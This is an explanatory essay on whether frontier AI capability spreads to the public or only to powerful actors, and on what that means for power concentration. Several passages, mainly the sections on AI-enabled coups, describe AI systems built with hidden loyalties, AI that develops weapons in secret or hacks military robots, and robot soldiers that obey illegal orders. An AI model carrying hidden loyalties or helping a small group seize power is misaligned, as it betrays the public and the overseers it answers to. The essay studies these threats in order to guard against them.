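# Who Receives Frontier AI Capability: Judging Whether It Spreads to the Public or Only to Other Powerful Actors

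## The diffusion of AI capability as a sign about power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Every model eventually loses this status. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, with a score of about 126 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability into one scale. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone could download, which scored about 152.

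Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, and the lag is the time it takes to reach a particular group after it first appears. AI that can do much of the work of companies, ministries and armies might lead to power concentration, where a small group has so much control over outcomes that most people can no longer contest it. A common counter-indicator, meaning an observation that lowers the estimated chance of power concentration, is a short lag before rivals catch up with the leading developer. How reassuring a short lag is depends on who the rivals are and whether anyone else catches up too.

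### How a capability spreads

The most expensive route is independent replication, in which another developer trains its own model until it can do the same things. Training takes compute (computing hardware and running time), and the price of a given result keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a small formal model. A developer that spends *i* dollars on training gets performance

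*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)),

where *H* converts dollars into computing operations and *A* converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. A fixed level of performance then costs less each year, which the authors call the access effect, and a fixed budget buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

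Pilz and colleagues follow one ability, "Capability X", through three kinds of actor. Large investors in compute reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and later individuals, academics and small collectives. By then the large investors have usually moved ahead, because the improvements that made Capability X affordable to others also gave them more performance for their money. They have also increased their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Later actors therefore normally reach only the level the leaders used to have. They can catch up fully on tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where extra performance eventually stops being useful. The middle stage, when mid-sized companies can afford Capability X but individuals still cannot, is the most relevant to questions of power.

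Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, costs less than finding the same abilities from scratch. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 150 corporate signatories, defends the technique as ordinary engineering but grants that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Distillation still takes engineers and a training budget, so it mostly helps other developers.

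The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, which anyone may download and run, and nobody can recall them afterwards. But recipients do not get everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Running a model to get outputs, which engineers call inference, also requires hardware.

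A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model through an app or a programming interface. This can make a capability available to a very large public on the day of release, but the developer keeps control by setting the price and deciding which requests to refuse. Some models are available only to organisations that the developer or a government has chosen, which is called restricted release.

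Theft is the remaining way capability could spread. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of highly capable models, but few newsrooms or small firms will try.

Replication and theft favour organisations that are already rich or armed, while open weights and paid access can bring AI capability to households. A single figure for "the lag" doesn't show which of these routes the capability took.

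### The standard inference

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He cited the fact that five major American companies were competing hard on frontier models, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He said the country had so far avoided "a monopolistic outcome that vests all power and control in a single entity", but added that the race could still change and that he expected open models to play a large role. Microsoft's letter similarly argues that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

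Written out in steps, the inference runs:

1. To take or keep power through AI, a small group needs capabilities that others lack.
2. Where lags are short, nobody holds a capability alone for long.
3. So short lags make power concentration less likely.

The lags are short by some measures. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026 at four months, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind in December.

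The premise about exclusive capability also has serious support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, lists exclusive access to abilities such as weapons development and cyber offence as one of three main risk factors. On its account, a takeover would stay hard if everyone had those abilities, because different actors could keep each other in check. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation that ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, also lists laggards catching up as one reason power might stay spread out.

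But Forethought's condition is that *everyone* has access. The evidence for short lags mostly concerns the next few developers on a leaderboard, or a file that somebody could in principle download. In step 1, "others" means all the people who might need to resist, but by step 2 it means the leader's nearest competitors.

Step 1 is also too strong. Forethought's remaining risk factors are AI workforces that obey only an institution's leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties. Both can arise without an exclusive lead, although such a lead makes them worse. For example, a head of state could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI bought from any of five vendors. Forethought therefore considers the danger significantly higher when there is a sole leading project, but still serious when several companies have similar ability.

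### Two worlds with the same lag

In both of the following invented worlds, on 1 January one company has a model that can read a few million pages of contracts, company filings and bank records and work out where public money went. By 1 May, five other companies and two governments have matched it.

In the narrow world, the capability spreads no further than eight organisations. The six companies use the full model themselves and for their largest clients, but they sell the public a weaker version that cannot manage a job of this size.

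In the wide world, one of the companies also publishes its model's weights on 1 May, and hosting firms run the model for a few dollars a job. It can be used by a newsroom with four reporters, a small builder who suspects competitors are rigging bids, or a household that wants to know why its water bill doubled.

A chart of the gap between the leader and its pursuers would show four months in both the narrow world and the wide one. Suppose a minister steers contracts to friends. In the narrow world, reporters investigating him need help from one of eight organisations. Two of these are governments, and the other six may be hoping for government contracts. In the wide world, the reporters can do the work themselves in an evening for little money. Their investigation may still fail, since the records may be secret or the courts slow. But many people might investigate the minister in the wide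 world, so he has more to reckon with than eight organisations.

An observation lowers the estimated chance of power concentration only if it is more likely where power stays spread out than where it concentrates. The four-month lag is good evidence against a single company pulling away from everybody else, and Sacks was entitled to use it that way. But it is no evidence against the narrow world, where capability spreads only to other powerful actors, because the lag would be the same there. In a hypothetical scenario of this kind from 80,000 Hours, an American company's rivals are only months behind, and the government responds by merging the country's AI projects under one council. Three years later, people with connections to the council or the big AI companies have the most advanced tools, while most citizens use limited consumer versions.

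### Elite and broad diffusion

In the narrow world, a capability spreads mainly to other large companies and governments, which is elite diffusion. In the wide world, diffusion is broad, and the capability reaches citizens, civil society groups and small firms in a form they can use for their own ends.

George Orwell drew a similar distinction about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945. He complained that the newspapers had hardly asked how difficult atomic bombs were to make. He proposed that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks and battleships among the expensive weapons, and muskets and rifles among the cheap ones. He expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years, but this did not reassure him, because a second owner would not help people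 who could never build one. AI differs in one important respect. A battleship stays expensive, whereas a trained model costs next to nothing to copy, so its owner can make an expensive capability cheap to obtain by publishing a file, though somebody still has to pay for the inference.

Elite and broad diffusion are the ends of a scale, and most real cases lie between them. One example is a dissident who wants an AI assistant to plan a protest. Gladstein (2026), who has trained activists at the Human Rights Foundation, points out in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank. He adds that the company can read what the user types and may have to hand it to a government. A dissident with a subscription therefore has the capability but can't safely use it for her own ends. Running a model on her own device would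 solve the privacy problem, but Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are still too weak for the agents activists need.

Mozilla gives more encouraging examples, such as a Māori-language broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These people own and control the technology they use, which is about as broad as diffusion can be. But a cassava model small enough to run on a phone is far from the frontier, so its spread is weak evidence about who receives frontier capability.

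AI capability can also spread only partway. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, recalls that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Anyone may read the source code, but it takes a programmer to do much with it. Open weights could likewise reach skilled firms, in the middle of the scale, and spread no further.

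### What counts as concentration

Judging how a short lag affects the chances of "power concentration" requires a sharper definition of the term. Drawing on Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Its extreme case has three components. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; that power severely disempowers a majority of people; and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Sacks was ruling out a single entity, but eight organisations acting together could meet this definition without any one of them winning the race.

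A short lag among rivals bears mainly on one part of acquiring power, which Stead and Hobbs call asymmetric software access, where one or a few actors have the best models and nobody else does. A short lag weakens the advantage of a single leader much more than that of a small group. Unequal hardware and the ability to profit from AI are separate mechanisms. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and they note that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

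A short lag before AI capability spreads has almost no direct bearing on whether the majority is disempowered. Most people could lose power through means such as mass surveillance, the loss of income from work, and others' control over what they read. A government can watch its citizens with the third-best model, and competition between suppliers may make that surveillance cheaper.

The spread of AI capability is mixed evidence about whether power will become entrenched. One mechanism for entrenchment is a capability lead that feeds on itself until no rival country or company can challenge the leader, and rivals catching up quickly is direct evidence against that. Another is what Stead and Hobbs call human redundancy. People have kept a stake in their societies because others needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government. That need gave them leverage, meaning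 things they could withhold or do that others had to take into account. If AI systems can replace all of these contributions, people lose that leverage, however many companies sell the systems. Courts, legislatures, auditors and the press might still hold the powerful back, but they would have to do so without a public whose refusal to cooperate would seriously hinder anyone.

### Questions for a judge of the sign

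Someone who wants to read a real case of catch-up as news about power has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Does competition among powerful actors protect anyone besides the competitors?
2. Which recipients, which capabilities and which kinds of access should count?
3. How long does each group wait, measured separately?
4. When a developer publishes weights, who can actually run the model or adapt it?
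5. When a developer limits a release, whom does it admit, and who makes that choice?
6. Do the people who gain access use it, and does their use change what powerful actors do?
7. How much misuse does wider access bring, and does that outweigh the protection it gives?
8. Taken together, do the answers raise the estimated chance of power concentration, lower it or leave it where it was?

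## Why competition among powerful actors may not protect everyone else

When several powerful organisations have similar AI, none can easily use it to overpower the rest, which also benefits people outside them. But a company can be safe from its rivals while its own employees, customers and neighbours lose whatever influence they had over it.

### What a capable rival prevents

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power. In their scenario, an AI project automates its own research and pulls far ahead. Its chief executive, or an official with authority over it, demands unrestricted use of the best models, citing productivity or national security. That person then has AI systems develop weapons in secret, with no human engineers who might blow the whistle, or has them hack the robots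 and drones that the country's army already uses.

Someone attempting a coup wouldn't have to defeat the whole army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview with Filan, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other and want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince every unit that the others have already joined. They capture the radio station, announce that they have won and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest stay quiet.

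Rivals with comparable AI make most of this harder. They can use their models to search the army's software for the same weaknesses and report them for repair. They can also inspect a competitor's systems for hidden loyalties, which Forethought fears auditors with much weaker AI would miss. And they can tell the wavering units that the announcement is false. Elite diffusion therefore lowers the chance of this kind of coup, which benefits everyone in the country, including people who never use a frontier model.

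Competition can offer protection only if the rivals stay close in ability. Forethought expects that once AI progress accelerates, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability, so a lag that looks short today might offer much less protection later.

### The argument that the protection stops there

In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a more gradual danger. In her scenario, AI progress speeds up and some organisations, a mixture of AI companies, chip suppliers and the governments that host them, become far more capable than everybody else. She suggests imagining that some companies grow to ten or a hundred times their size, with staff who work around the clock, while others stay as they are.

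In Hadshar's scenario, powerful organisations compete mostly without robot armies, by turning public opinion against their opponents and making deals with anyone who might stand in their way. In the extreme version, a handful of people make the political decisions that matter. Elite diffusion that went badly might look like the milder version, in which a fairly broad set of organisations becomes "the new powers that be" and elections no longer have much effect.

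The argument that this could happen despite real competition rests on five claims:

1. Most people have influence over powerful organisations largely because those organisations need them.
2. AI labour reduces that need for every organisation that has it, however many there are.
3. Rivalry pushes each organisation to replace people sooner than it otherwise would.
4. Rivals can agree to divide control among themselves.
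5. Fewer and fewer people may run each rival.

The argument depends mostly on the claims about need, which describe what Stead and Hobbs call human redundancy. As long as organisations need people, people can bargain with them, and having several organisations to choose from strengthens their position. The remaining claims explain why competition might not make up for the loss if that need disappears.

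### How rivals come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that rulers' dependence on taxpayers, soldiers and officials may do even more than elections to make states serve their citizens' interests. If a government badly mistreats the families of its police and soldiers, the police and soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it.

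Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers took power by force but eventually made way for a more democratic government because so many parts of society disliked how the country was doing. The officers needed other people's cooperation for the country to function. Davidson says that such a regime might be able to replace those people with sufficiently powerful AI.

The economy depends on people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of American GDP goes to labour and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Wages pay for much of that spending. A worker who loses her job to AI can no longer strike, and she has less money to take to a competitor when a company treats her badly.

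Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, separates two risks. The first is that a few AI companies come to dominate the world economy, which he notes depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with frontier models. The second is that elites stop depending on the masses, and so have no incentive to keep up public education or support a basic income. This second risk does not depend on how easily or cheaply others can catch up.

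Other companies catching up with the leading AI developer could even make things worse for everyone else. Suppose a port employs 2,000 dockers, who can stop its trade by walking out. If only one company sells AI that can run the cranes and handle the paperwork, it can charge almost as much as the dockers cost, and the port's owner may not bother to switch. If six companies sell it, competition lowers the price and the owner probably will switch, so the dockers lose their leverage sooner.

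States that live off oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. Kulveit and colleagues point to research on these "rentier states", which can act more independently of their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. But they don't all treat people badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had large oil revenues and, for decades, a single ruler whom the people couldn't vote out. Oman's sultan built schools and hospitals, and child mortality fell very fast, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor. Norway kept its democracy and shared the money widely, but its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil.

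The leverage argument therefore seems a better guide to whether people lose influence than to whether they become poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people may be richer than today and enjoy low crime and efficient public services, yet have less and less say in how anything works. Oil states are also a mild test of the argument, because even the richest still need people to staff the police and the ministries.

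How far the argument applies to AI depends on how completely AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Hadshar accepts that progress is crucial. If AI had never advanced beyond its late-2025 level, she would have expected power to become only moderately concentrated, within the range already seen in history. And if AI could do everything except, say, maintain power stations, the people who maintain them would have a great deal of leverage, though they might use it mainly for themselves.

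### Why rivalry might not slow this down

A monopolist can afford to keep staff it doesn't need, but a firm with five close rivals often can't. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand more decisions to AI. If human review slows a firm's growth by three percentage points a year, after ten years the firm will be about a quarter smaller than a rival that started at the same size but dropped the review.

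Employment law also puts human workers at a disadvantage. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules when they hire people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems carry few equivalent costs. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to take over, which would leave human workers less skilled as AI improves.

Armies are under similar pressure. Forethought thinks they will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons in normal times, but that war, or the threat of it, could lead them to deploy such weapons hastily. In one example, officials buy robot soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has made clear which comes first, so in some situations they would obey illegal orders, including orders that could help the head of state stage a coup.

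All this assumes that competition pushes organisations to replace people, which happens only where AI has become good enough that employing people costs more than they contribute. Where patients insist on human doctors, or human review catches expensive mistakes, competition favours organisations that keep people.

Rivals may also stop competing over anything that matters to outsiders. Orwell thought this was the most likely result of the atomic bomb. He expected the great powers to tacitly agree never to use it on each other and to keep it for threatening people who couldn't retaliate. They would go on "ruling the world between them" because none of them could conquer the others.

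Agreements like this often break down because each side suspects the other of cheating. Hadshar raises the possibility that AI systems could enforce them permanently, so that a few regimes each keep a share of the world's resources. She isn't sure this will be technically possible. If it were, it would remove one of the main ways tyrannies have ended, which is defeat by rivals. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and, in her view, eventually outcompeted the Soviet Union.

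The claim that rivals can settle with each other is in some tension with the claim that rivalry forces them to automate. Organisations that can make binding deals could also agree to keep human soldiers or to replace workers more slowly, if they wanted to. But they might instead race while each still hopes to win, and settle once it is clear that nobody will. By then they would have replaced many of the people who could have objected.

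The number of rivals also doesn't reflect how many people control each one. If eight organisations each have 20,000 employees, 160,000 people could refuse an instruction, resign or talk to a reporter. If AI instead does nearly all the work and answers to five executives in each organisation, forty people control all eight.

Forethought describes how access to AI could narrow inside an AI developer. Many employees can use the company's strongest models today, often with few safeguards, because they need them for their research. Once AI does the research, the company has less reason to let those employees use the models, and its leaders may be the only people left with full access. Replacing people with AI could have a starker effect in an army. Davidson says that American soldiers are very loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, which makes it very hard for a president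 to recruit them for a coup. He thinks that under current law the army might be free to program robot soldiers simply to obey the commander in chief.

Smaller workforces would also make rivals less useful to the public, because companies and governments learn a lot about each other's misconduct from former employees, and there would be fewer of them.

### Soldiers, votes and expensive weapons

If people have leverage because rulers need them, they should have gained most when rulers needed them most. War is a good test because the number of soldiers states needed has varied widely over centuries of fighting.

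In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses for military purposes. He expected societies with a higher ratio to be more equal, all else being the same, because rulers have to offer more to people they rely on to fight. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post about his work, explains that he thought military organisation shapes a society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence.

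But military service doesn't always bring rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet many in the South still couldn't vote until 1965. Levy argues that groups differ in how well they can convert service into civilian rewards, and he treats the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect this.

Andreski also worried about a single state dominating the world. He believed that modern transport and communications, together with the growing superiority of armies over unarmed civilians, would make it fairly easy for that state to keep the world's population down. He doubted that even the United States would stay liberal in that position. Competition between great powers guards against a single world ruler, but it does nothing about the superiority of each power's army over its own civilians.

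*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, armies often had to live off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. France made the first major use of railways in war in 1859, and from around then armies grew sharply, in some cases to about a tenth of the population. They shrank again after about 1970, when cruise missiles and other guided weapons let states strike accurately from a distance. Onorato and colleagues are more confident about the effect of railways than the effect of missiles, because they can't rule out that states acquired missiles for reasons that also made them cut their armies.

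These states were rivals for most of that time. When railways made mass armies the best way to win, competition drove governments to enlist millions of people, but once guided weapons became available, the same governments could compete with far fewer. Competition among the powerful therefore seems to raise the value of ordinary people when the rivals need them and lower it when machines do the job better. *The "new" military and income inequality* (2012) proposes that an army that spends its money on high-tech weapons no longer offers unskilled and unemployed people a job and a chance to advance.

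The era of mass armies did bring benefits for civilians. Starke (2018), in *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century*, reports that mass war encouraged the growth of welfare states across the industrialised world, though he thinks future wars probably won't. The evidence on voting is more mixed. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examine countries from 1817 onwards, excluding those where all men could already vote. Their 1,371 observations each cover one country in one year and include 47 extensions of the male vote to further social classes. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war. It had no detectable effect on votes for women, other steps towards democracy or the risk of coups.

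The timing fits a bargain in which the state asks men to risk their lives and gives them the vote in return. It fits less well with rulers fearing their own conscripts, because that danger should have been greatest just after a war, when armed men came home. But forty-seven cases is a small sample, and wars change more than the need for soldiers.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give fear of revolt a larger role. They argue that nineteenth-century elites in western Europe extended the franchise to prevent revolution. The elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but people had good reason to expect them to break that promise once the unrest ended. The vote was harder to take back, so extending it made the promise believable. The findings on conscription cast doubt on the idea that elites feared armies of returning soldiers, but they do not rule out fear of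 riots and uprisings by civilians.

On both accounts, ordinary people gained the vote when they could seriously harm those in power by refusing to fight or by rebelling. AI could weaken both threats. An army of machines needs few conscripts, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect. More encouragingly, when armies shrank after 1970, Western democracies did not take the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. But they still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and AI might remove all three needs at once.

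Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour despotism has a mixed record. He was right that the nuclear powers would avoid using the bomb on each other. But he also thought the bomb made the outlook for subject peoples "still more hopeless", and within thirty years most of the European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent. Several countries with nuclear weapons are democracies. One likely reason is that a bomb can't do most of a government's work, such as collecting taxes or policing a colony, so rulers who had it still needed people. AI could do much of this work, so Orwell's pessimism fits AI better than it fit the bomb.

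His comparison with rifles, however, may make wide access to AI look more protective than it is. A farmer with a rifle can resist by force, while a newsroom with a frontier model has only evidence and must rely on courts, voters or officials to act on it.

### How rivals might protect people after all

Ambitious leaders have often looked for allies among the people below them. In 1867 Britain's Conservative government passed a reform that went further than the Liberals had proposed and roughly doubled the electorate in England and Wales. Starke notes that the term "welfare state" became popular in English during the Second World War as a democratic alternative to the Nazi "warfare state", which suggests that rival systems compete for loyalty as well as territory. Governments with advanced AI might likewise compete to share more of its profits with citizens.

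This reply, that rivals will still need people, holds if the public keeps something that can change the outcome of a contest between rivals, such as votes that determine who governs. Hadshar describes how this might fail in the United States. In this scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates are people those companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters get richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

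Her example works best if the companies want roughly the same things. If two of them backed candidates with opposite policies, voters might have a real choice on the issues that divided the companies. They would have less say on anything the companies agreed about, such as keeping taxes on AI low.

People can also leave for a better ruler, but this protects them only if another ruler wants them or feels obliged to let them in. Leaving takes no organisation, and the threat to leave is stronger when there are more places to go, so elite diffusion should help. The possibility of exit also makes it harder for rivals to divide control, because a ruler who wants more subjects has a reason to break the deal and take in a neighbour's. More than two million East Germans moved to the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, which it did because it was losing doctors, engineers and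 factory workers. A ruler with plenty of AI labour might be glad to see people go, and other rulers might have no use for them either.

It is much easier to leave a company. A customer who dislikes one AI supplier can cancel her subscription and switch to another within minutes. Suppliers will care about this as long as customers like her provide a good part of their income, but they will care less if most of their revenue comes from governments and other large companies.

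Lower prices are probably the most dependable benefit of competition. If six companies sell similar models, none of them can charge much more than its costs for long. Households can then afford legal or medical help that used to be too expensive, and the companies' owners have smaller profits to spend on political influence. On this argument, people may lose leverage as workers, but the companies that replace them will not become overwhelmingly rich and powerful.

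For low prices to protect households, competition has to extend to the most capable models, including any that companies keep for their own use. Households also need enough income to take advantage of those prices, and the savings must not all go to the owners of chips, land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outcompete people for such resources, making food and housing less affordable even as the economy grows. Cheap AI also doesn't necessarily give households any more influence over the company that supplies it, just as hospital care in Oman gave patients no say over the sultan.

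Rivals also have good reasons to expose each other. A company that catches a competitor building a secret loyalty into military software might win the contract, and an opposition politician can gain office by proving that a minister is corrupt. The risk of exposure makes quiet agreements among rivals riskier and limits what a few people at the top of one organisation can get away with. Exposure by rivals also needs very little diffusion of AI capability, since one rival with good enough AI and something to gain may be able to do it.

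When a powerful actor exposes a rival's misconduct, somebody still has to act on it, which is one argument for giving the institutions that check these actors strong AI of their own. Rivals also have little reason to expose conduct they all share. If six companies have each replaced most of their staff with AI that obeys the chief executive, none of them gains much by exposing another for it.

Hadshar also describes how a measure against one powerful group can strengthen another. Audits for secret loyalties, for example, make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But they would prevent a well-meaning company from using a hidden loyalty to switch off systems that a government was misusing to seize power.

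The most hopeful reply, which Hadshar makes herself, is that AI could help large numbers of people coordinate. Many people each have a little power today, and if AI tools made it easy for them to act together, the majority might become much more powerful than it has ever been. For example, tenants with the same landlord might never find out that they share a complaint. An AI assistant could find them, draft a common demand and check how many would withhold rent if enough others did.

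This challenges the claim that ordinary people will have little leverage left. A rough formula shows what it would take. If people withdraw their cooperation, the cost they impose on a ruler or an employer is about

*C* = *N* × *s* × *v*,

where *N* is the number of people, *s* is the share of them who act together and *v* is the cost of losing one person's cooperation. Better coordination raises *s*, while AI labour lowers *v*. If AI tools raised *s* from 5% to 50%, people would have ten times as much leverage. But if AI also took over nine-tenths of what each person contributed, they would be back where they started. And *s* can never exceed 100%, whereas *v* can fall almost to zero.

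Coordination would help most before AI has replaced many people. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why the vote was extended, people can use a period of strength to win gains that outlast it. Today's equivalents might be a legal right to a share of AI profits, or a ban on putting an army's machines under one person's control.

To do any of this, large groups need capable AI they can trust with their plans. If only governments and big companies have it, they can coordinate better than the public and watch the public's attempts to coordinate. More competition among them won't help the public much unless at least one of them also lets unions, tenants' groups and ordinary households use the tools.

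## Choosing which recipients, capabilities and kinds of access to count

A tenants' union with a chatbot subscription and an air force with its own data centre both have access to AI. Anyone measuring how AI capability spreads must therefore decide which recipients to track separately, which capabilities to follow and how much control over a model counts as access. These choices can determine the result. For example, if all users are grouped together, a chatbot that a defence ministry gives to two million staff looks like broad diffusion.

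### Recipients

Eight groups cover most cases:

1. the leading developer's insiders, meaning executives and staff who can use its models before release or with fewer restrictions
2. rival developers
3. governments and militaries, including police and intelligence services
4. large firms that buy AI, such as banks and supermarket chains
5. small firms
6. checking institutions, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and the press
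7. civil society, such as unions, charities and campaign groups
8. individuals who use AI for their own purposes

Spread within the first four groups is elite diffusion, and spread to small firms, civil society and individuals is broad diffusion. Institutions that check power fall in between. A parliament, for example, is part of the state, but better AI may help it restrain a minister.

Insiders need their own entry because a company's executives may have a capability that most of its employees, customers and shareholders have never seen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how developers use AI inside their own companies, warns that insiders could stage a coup, or could gain power by accident as governments come to depend on their company's systems for critical operations.

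Outsiders often can't see what AI a government uses, so *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for traces of AI-assisted writing in public documents. Its ten government-related sources showed almost no such traces in 2021, but by 2026 four of them showed statistically significant signs. This method can detect officials drafting reports with AI, but not an intelligence service searching phone records with it. A government with a blank entry may therefore still be using AI in ways that outsiders don't know about.

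Some recipients could go in more than one group. Asking who could order a recipient to stop using the capability, or to use it differently, usually helps to place it. A start-up that a large company owns belongs with its owner, even if it has only nine employees and its own brand. If the large company has only a minority stake, the start-up may count as a small firm, unless it also depends on that company for computing it couldn't get elsewhere.

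Under the same test, parts of one university can fall into different groups. A law clinic that sues the defence ministry works like civil society, while a laboratory that does secret research for the ministry is closer to the military. One person can also count in two ways. A nurse who uses a model through her hospital's account counts as part of the hospital, which can close the account. When she uses a subscription she pays for at home, she counts as an individual.

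Whether a small country's government counts as a powerful actor depends on what the judge is worried about. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and no army. If the worry is that a few great powers will dominate the world, Iceland's government is a weak recipient, and giving it a frontier model is mildly reassuring. If the worry is that Icelanders will lose their say over their government, that government is probably the most powerful recipient in the country.

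### Capabilities

A general score for AI ability can hide large differences between the abilities that matter for power. Coding ability lets a charity build software it couldn't otherwise afford, and makes a large company less dependent on its programmers. Skill in cyber operations matters more directly, because those who have it can steal secrets, shut down a power grid or repair their own systems before an attack.

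*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models on cyber tasks. On short tasks that test a single skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, it only got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from any of its cyber results.

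Even "cyber" can be too broad a category. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the most capable models achieved in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Someone who recorded only the overall scores would have missed that the most dangerous part of the capability had not yet spread to K3.

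The ability to persuade may be easier to spread. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the opinions of almost 77,000 British adults moved when they discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Across the models, ten times more training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the effect. Techniques aimed at persuasion added more to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

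The researchers had the small model produce at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations. A campaign group would need a similar second model, as well as a way to reach voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found clear differences among frontier models, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, so "access to a frontier model" is a vague description of what a campaign has received.

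Surveillance depends much more on what a recipient already has. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian rule, lists advanced hardware, highly integrated datasets and biometric models among the things regimes invest in to watch their populations. Giving everyone a face-recognition model would do little to even out a government's advantage, because a household has no national camera network or identity database to connect it to. Stead and Hobbs call this sort of inequality "asymmetric advantage from AI", and one of their examples is a government that combines AI with its security apparatus to repress its citizens.

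Strategic analysis means working out plans, negotiating positions and how opponents are likely to react. It is most useful to someone with private information and many options, which favours an army's general staff over a tenants' union deciding whether to withhold rent. But the general staff already employs analysts, while the tenants may never have been able to afford advice. Since it's unclear who gains more, an assessor should record strategic analysis separately and not assume that it follows the same pattern as surveillance.

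### Kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, ranks release options from fully closed to fully open by what the developer releases. For questions about power, it is more useful to rank access by how much control the recipient has, and to ask who could take that access away. A government can ban or seize things on its own territory at any level of access, so the table lists only the others who could take access away.

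| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Who can cut the holder off |
|---|---|---|
| Using a product | Ask a model for help in an app | The developer, or whoever runs the app |
| Calling a model through a paid interface | Build the model into other software and send it thousands of requests | The developer, or a company reselling access |
| Adapting a model | Train it further on the holder's own examples | The developer, if the adapted model stays on its servers |
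| Holding the weights | Keep, copy, inspect and change the model | Nobody can recall the copy |
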